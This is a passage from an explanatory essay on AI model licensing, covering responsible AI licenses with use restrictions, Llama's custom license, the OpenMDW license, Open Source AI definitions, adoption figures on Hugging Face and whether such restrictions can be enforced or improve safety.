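If B left the restrictions out, probably nobody can enforce them against C. Copyright binds people who never agreed to anything, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and C didn't. A single distributor who omits the restrictions, by mistake or on purpose, would therefore free everyone who gets the model from them. This adds weight to Mitchell's complaint that the license requires B to make its users "comply" with the restrictions but never states that they must "agree" to them, the word lawyers associate with a contract.

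An open source license on weights has the same weakness, since it also grants rights under a copyright that may not exist. If there is no copyright, a developer who was counting on a restriction loses it, but a user of a model under an open source license loses little, because nobody has a copyright to assert against them.

### What Arora and Fontana said about RAILs

Arora and Fontana write that RAILs' restrictions prevent them from satisfying the Open Source Definition, and that some RAIL advocates "no doubt" want the definition relaxed to admit them. The RAIL Initiative, however, says that its aim is not to preach about what counts as open.

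Arora and Fontana applied the same standard to fellow open source developers. After GitHub released Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, some of these developers objected to companies training models on their work. Users of the GPL, a license Fontana helped write, were prominent among them. Arora and Fontana could see why these developers might want licenses that forbid training, but they wrote that any open source license should permit it and that a ban would depart from open source norms just as RAILs do.

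The article generally advises being "skeptical about making copyright licensing do more than it should". Arora and Fontana worried that people would misjudge what they could license and make unenforceable agreements. They quoted Luis Villa, the lawyer who had questioned Fontana about software freedom in 2018, as saying that the community had long treated licenses as the only acceptable way to regulate behavior and had neglected codes of conduct. They also suggested that some good practices, such as publishing information about training data, could become social expectations without any license requiring them. This may work for developers who care about their reputation, but it does little to solve the problem posed by someone like C.

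### Llama and the custom licenses

Companies have also written their own model licenses, which often mix rules against harm with rules that protect the company's business. Meta's license for its Llama models is the best-known example. TechTarget reports that the license limits commercial use by companies with more than a certain number of users, forbids using Llama to train competing models, and restricts use by location and purpose. A separate acceptable-use policy lists the forbidden uses, and the license requires users to follow it.

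RedMonk's co-founder Stephen O'Grady was an early critic of the limit on large companies, saying of Llama 2 in ZDNET's *Open source isn't ready for generative AI* (2023), "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Fontana made a similar complaint about the whole group of licenses. Vaughan-Nichols reports in *Red Hat's take on open-source AI* (2025) that Fontana noted many of them discriminate against fields of endeavor or groups while still being presented as open. Llama's license does both, since the user limit singles out a group of companies and the acceptable-use policy rules out fields of use.

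Fontana told TechTarget in 2026 that such licenses are usually unfamiliar and written for one company's models. He said their elaborate use restrictions "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret", and that this difficulty and the unclear drafting create "a degree of legal risk" that a real open source license does not.

This claim is different from his earlier two. A license can be risky for users even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because a company has to decide whether to use the model before any court has ruled. The history of OpenRAIL-M supports his point about the drafting. Paragraph 7 of that license told users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model. BigScience had critical failures in mind, but some people read the clause as forcing them to pay for every update, even a worse one, and a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, removed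 it. The RAIL Initiative also advises anyone whose use is forbidden but harmless to ask the licensor for permission, which open source licenses make unnecessary.

Part of the problem could be fixed, though. OpenRAIL-M is a standard form that many developers can share, so lawyers could get used to it as they did with the GPL. Better drafting would help too, but some restrictions, such as item 9, would still call for judgment.

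### Where Fontana sets the minimum

Fontana told TechTarget that nobody should call a model "open source AI" unless its weights and any accompanying software are under open source licenses. He is more flexible about training data. Vaughan-Nichols reports that at a panel in November 2024, Fontana called it "highly impractical" to demand that developers of large language models publish their training data. In 2026 he acknowledged strong arguments that training data is the AI equivalent of source code, but did not include it in his minimum requirements.

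In May, the digital ministers of the G7 countries also sorted AI models into four categories, based partly on whether their licenses restrict use (G7, 2026). A model whose weights come under a license with use restrictions is only "Weights Available AI". "Open Weights AI" must have an open source license for its weights and the code needed to run it. The two "Open Source AI" categories also require the training code and the training data, though the lower one accepts detailed information about any data the developer can't share.

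O'Grady applied these categories to 68 prominent models, and TechTarget's article cites his results. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* gives the breakdown:

| Category | Models |
|---|---|
| Closed | 28 |
| Weights Available AI | 20 |
| Open Weights AI | 20 |
| Open Source AI, with or without open data | 0 |

So half of the downloadable models had licenses that Fontana would reject. O'Grady chose competitive models, which left out a few fully open ones such as OLMo, from the research institute AI2. Developers are also moving in different directions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, dropped its use restrictions and adopted the permissive MIT license, while RedMonk reports that Moonshot, a rival of DeepSeek, made its terms stricter. Meta turned from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, in spring 2026.

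### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation has tried to solve the copyright problem with a new license. OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets in a single text, so it still grants useful rights if weights turn out not to be copyrightable. It has no use restrictions, and *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* says people can modify and redistribute models "for any purpose". Nvidia has adopted the license, and IBM helped develop it.

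Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no "compelling reason" to prefer the license to Apache 2.0, which people in both software and AI already understand, and that he knew of no Red Hat project planning to use it. He also raised a problem with a clause that ends the license rights of anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Some open source licenses do this for patent suits, but including copyright could penalize programmers who believe that the developer misused their code in training.

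Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on August 13. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, welcomed the submission because he wanted to see what the community thought of an issue that had concerned him. Three days later, Fontana warned that a developer could split a model's parts across several sites, so that users might not understand what they stood to lose from a lawsuit. Dolan replied that the OSI had approved a comparable clause in a license from OCLC Research. He also argued, in a passage Fontana quoted, that the OSD does not address what may end a license.

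Fontana had resisted this literal reading in 2018. When McCoy Smith asked anyone who wanted extra tests, such as Freedom 0, to explain how they would work, Fontana answered in *For Approval* that the OSI's review process already requires it to consider software freedom. According to a message from Dolan, Fontana also opposed treating OpenMDW as a special "AI license" with a "presumably looser" standard. By September the thread had passed 90 messages, and RedMonk thought the objections might still prevent the license's approval.

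### Red Hat's position and its interests

Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, set out an official company position close to Fontana's in January 2025. He wrote that Red Hat sees open source-licensed weights, combined with open source software, as the minimum for open source AI. He argued that most people improve a model by adjusting its weights rather than going back to the training data, so they need the weights with all the permissions of an open source license.

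That May, Red Hat announced a partnership with Meta and support for Llama 4 on its AI products from the day of the model's release. This suggests that Red Hat considered the legal risk of Llama's license manageable, at least for customers who wanted the model enough. It does not strictly contradict Wright, since a company can support a model without calling it open source.

Red Hat also benefits from the line that Wright drew. Its paid products include IBM's Granite models, which have an open source license. RedMonk found that IBM does not publish Granite's training code, so the models fall short of the G7's definition of open source AI but can meet Red Hat's. And if Red Hat built its products on a model under OpenRAIL-M, it would have to include the forbidden uses in its customer contracts and require customers to comply. This doesn't make Fontana wrong about what the licenses say or how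 hard they are to interpret, and he disagreed with OpenMDW, a license that IBM, Red Hat's parent company, had helped to create. But the problems he describes mainly affect companies that distribute and use models, and he has said much less about the people use restrictions are supposed to protect.

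## What is the safety case for use restrictions, and do they work?

The case for use restrictions begins with the harm a model might do to people. The researchers behind RAILs worried that developers were releasing AI without enough thought about its ethics. According to the Open Source Initiative's panel summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, one inspiration was the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The researchers wanted AI developers to regulate themselves and to establish norms for the field.

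### A middle course between releasing and withholding

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that a research team with a new model often has to either release it without restrictions or keep it private. If the team releases it, it gives up any say over how people use the model. If the team keeps it private, outsiders can't verify the results, audit the model or build on it. A license with use restrictions lets the team share the model while prohibiting the uses that worry it most.

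Large companies already restrict use through the contracts for their online services. McDuff and colleagues mention OpenAI, whose policies forbade generating content for election campaigns, and Microsoft, which limited access to its face recognition service to customers it manages. A university lab rarely has the lawyers to write such terms, or a service it can shut off. A standard license gives the lab the terms, but not the ability to cut off access when someone breaks them.

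McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are best placed to handle a new technology in the long term, but they think AI is moving too fast for legislation to keep up. They also argue that some risks depend on the particular model. A translation system that makes many errors may be fine for amusement but dangerous for medical or legal documents, and a general law can hardly specify which systems are good enough for each use. PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, also favors use restrictions. It prefers models that are highly open but have a license "which does not allow unethical usage".

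The translation example is persuasive because it doesn't assume that anybody is malicious. If a hospital learns from the license that the developers consider their model unfit for medical documents, it has a good reason to comply. But the hospital could learn the same thing from ordinary documentation. McDuff and colleagues reply that model cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, have no explicit mechanism for enforcement. So a license mainly adds the possibility of enforcement, and much of the safety case depends on what that possibility is worth.

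The effect on safety also depends on what the developer would have done without the license. Restrictions might prevent some misuse compared with an unrestricted release, but releasing the model under them makes misuse easier than keeping it private, since people can download it. If a worried team releases a model only because it can attach restrictions, and those restrictions don't work, the license has made misuse easier.

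There is little evidence on what developers would have done without use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four experienced researchers and software developers who had released projects under responsible AI licenses. One described a tension between wanting to share and "concerns within the community" about how people would use the model. The dilemma sounds real, but all four had chosen a license with restrictions, so the interviews can't show whether they would otherwise have kept their work private. Restrictions were evidently not essential for some developers. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, note that the image generator Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open source one and back again, and that DeepSeek dropped its restrictions with its R1 model.

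### How many models have these licenses?

McDuff and colleagues have twice counted the licenses on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing AI models. The last row of the table is an estimate based on their 2025 paper, which gives a share of 12.1 percent among almost 650,000 licensed models.

| Date | Models under RAILs | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
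| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

Between the last two counts, the number of models nearly doubled but their share halved. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number. The share may have fallen by more than half, because the 2025 paper does not distinguish RAILs from other licenses with use restrictions, whereas the 2024 paper counted Llama 2's license separately.

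The most recent figures, published in May, come from RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models. OpenRAIL was the third most common family of licenses, after Apache and MIT. More than two thirds of the licensed models had an OSI-approved license. OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's newer permissive license for models, is still little used. A census by OpenMDW (2026) found 48 groups of models under it, from 12 groups of publishers.

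Counts like these can mislead. A RAIL has to be passed on, so someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion must keep its restrictions whether or not they agree with them. In 2024, text-to-image models were the most common type under such licenses, and many of those repositories probably reflect a single decision by Stable Diffusion's developers to use a RAIL. Most models also have few users. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. In the 2024 count, RAILs ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads.

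Counting only RAILs misses the custom licenses of large companies. Gabriel Toscano, a fellow of the Open Source Initiative, studied 20,069 models whose name or description included the word "open", and presented the results in October 2025. The most common RAIL in this sample covered 111 models, while four versions of Llama's license covered 633. Toscano also found that leading AI companies generally put restrictive custom licenses on their largest models and permissive licenses on smaller or older ones. Use restrictions therefore probably reach more people than you would estimate from the number of RAILs alone.

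### What do developers forbid?

For the 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues collected 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses ban discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protect privacy. They differ on medicine, the military and malware. BigCode's license forbids making malware, but the BigScience license, which covers BLOOM, has no such clause, so using BLOOM to write malware would breach the license only if a more general clause applied.

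McDuff and colleagues concluded that the licenses needed standard wording, with room to customize it for fields such as medicine. They acknowledged that an AI system built from parts under different RAILs will most likely have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. Stallman raised the same problem with ethical software licenses. Someone would still have to compare the lists of banned uses, though standard clauses would make this easier.

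To make standardization easier, the group built a website that generates licenses. Users choose what they are licensing and whether to allow open, proprietary or research-only use. Every license includes ten restrictions, and users can add any of 15 others. The site opened in March 2024, and over the next 14 months people generated 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code.

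The results offer little support for the "community-driven consensus" that McDuff and colleagues see in them. Everyone who used the site had to accept the ten mandatory clauses, including a ban on weaponry and warfare. The most popular optional clause, on deceiving people, appears in only 25 percent of the licenses. The two clauses on activities that risk death or bodily harm appear in 14 and 13 percent. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator could lead to such harm. Research-only licenses were the most popular type, so many users apparently wanted more control than an OpenRAIL gives them. The figures also count licenses people generated rather than models they released, although McDuff and colleagues do list some real projects, including vision systems for use at sea and for self-driving cars.

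### Does anyone check compliance?

In 2025, McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and warned that without such tools, people may grow cynical about the licenses.

Use restrictions are hard to enforce because they concern what someone does with a model, often in private. Open source developers look for license violations by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and relying on community reports. A scan can detect code under a RAIL in a product, but it can't easily detect that a customer is using the product to harass people. McDuff and colleagues hope that fingerprints hidden in a model, or watermarks in what it generates, will help to trace misuse. Even then, somebody has to notice the harmful output, connect it to a user and decide to act, and a small research group may lack the resources.

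Restrictions can also fail to reach the user. RedMonk mentions models that carry an Apache license even though their developers trained them using Llama, whose license does not allow this. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an audit of licenses on Hugging Face and in the applications built on its models and datasets, found systemic non-compliance. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that when people use an open-weight model through a cloud service, the legal obligations still apply in theory, but in practice nobody can see the license.

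McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet tested these clauses, though developers may be enforcing them through private settlements. Neither of the papers by McDuff and colleagues measures whether a restriction has prevented any misuse. The adoption figures show that many developers are willing to attach these terms to their work, but they show little about what happens afterward.

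### Who would obey the license?

Use restrictions could plausibly deter organizations with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but people set on doing harm are likely to ignore a license. Someone who uses a model for fraud already risks prison, and a possible lawsuit from a research group is unlikely to change their mind. *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023), from GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, predicts that the restrictions will "at the very least, deter some", but offers no data for this.

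So restrictions should work best on identifiable users whose plans are lawful but forbidden by the license. One example is a police department that wants to predict who will commit crimes, where the law allows it. McDuff and colleagues have such cases in mind when they write that developers may want their own rules where regulation is too weak or absent. Freedom 0 also matters most in these cases. Both sides can agree that fraud should be illegal, but they disagree about whether a model's author should be able to forbid what a legislature has permitted.

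GitLab's own criticisms are more practical. It calls the word "open" in the name of OpenRAIL-M misleading. It also repeats Mitchell and Villa's concern that some requirements are too vague to comply with, and points out that the license doesn't address how its restrictions will interact with AI laws. The license and the law should rarely contradict each other outright, since a user can normally comply with both by avoiding whatever either forbids. The license is more likely to keep forbidding something that regulators have learned to supervise. The BigScience license, for example, bans medical advice even from a system that a regulator has approved. The license generator's mandatory clause on medicine is better, because it bans only systems without the necessary accreditation and makes exceptions for supervised use.

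The lawyer Kate Downing has made a broader objection, that licensing can't balance "open" with "responsible". The history of Dolma, AI2's collection of training text, gives her objection some support. AI2 first released Dolma under a license with use restrictions, then moved it to an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, the change enabled AI2 to release the OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. RAIL proponents never promised openness in this sense, but the example shows that a restriction on one component can limit what people may do with everything they build from it.

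GitLab criticized the license but considered it a net benefit, mainly as a signal that AI ethics matter. It quotes the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which described OpenRAILs as "a communication instrument among AI communities" rather than burdensome legal mechanisms. On this view, it matters less whether anyone can win a lawsuit. But developers can send that signal without a license term. Microsoft, for example, releases its Phi models under an open source license and separately asks users to obey the law and think carefully before high-risk uses. A binding term may send a stronger signal, but only to people who read licenses, and almost 70 percent of the models in RedMonk's scan had no license.

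### Removing the ability instead

McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't track violations may try to disable a model's abilities in certain areas. The Chinese AI company Moonshot took a related approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practiced. Moonshot then tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws. It solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these cuts.

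This measure affects everyone who downloads the model, including criminals, and nobody has to identify them or take them to court. But a license can forbid attacking other people's systems while allowing a company to test its own, whereas removing training data weakens the model for both purposes. The reduction was also modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking than K3. And because people can modify open weights, someone could try to train the missing skills back in. Still, Moonshot could measure the effect of its precaution, which McDuff and colleagues could not do for use restrictions.

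### The OSI's answer

The panel mentioned at the start of this section was part of the OSI's work on a definition of open source AI. Daniel McDuff, Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee, who had helped develop RAILs, discussed with Luis Villa whether OpenRAILs should count as open source. Some people argued against diluting the term "open source" and said that models with use restrictions needed another name, such as "responsible source". The summary records no decision.

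The OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. McDuff and colleagues write that the OSI began work on the definition partly in response to the spread of use restrictions. The definition requires the freedom to use an AI system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. The first of these is free software's Freedom 0, which Fontana had found missing from the OSD in 2020. The definition makes allowances for training data that developers can't release, such as personal information, but none for use restrictions, so an OpenRAIL can't satisfy it.

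Proponents of RAILs do not dispute Fontana's claim that these licenses are not open source, and McDuff and colleagues call the conflict with the four freedoms "obvious". The safety case offers a reason to choose such a license anyway.

The safety case only partly answers Fontana's doubts about enforceability. A license can state a norm, and perhaps influence careful users, even if no court would uphold it. But whether it also provides a legal ground to act depends on the courts, and the safety case doesn't settle whether copyright covers model weights or who could sue.

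The claim about legal risk is more complicated because the risk is partly intentional. A company that avoids a forbidden use for fear of a lawsuit is doing what the license's drafters hoped. Fontana complains that vague terms also create risk for companies whose uses the drafters would not have objected to. Standard clauses could reduce that problem, but only if they are worded clearly enough for a company to tell whether its use is allowed.
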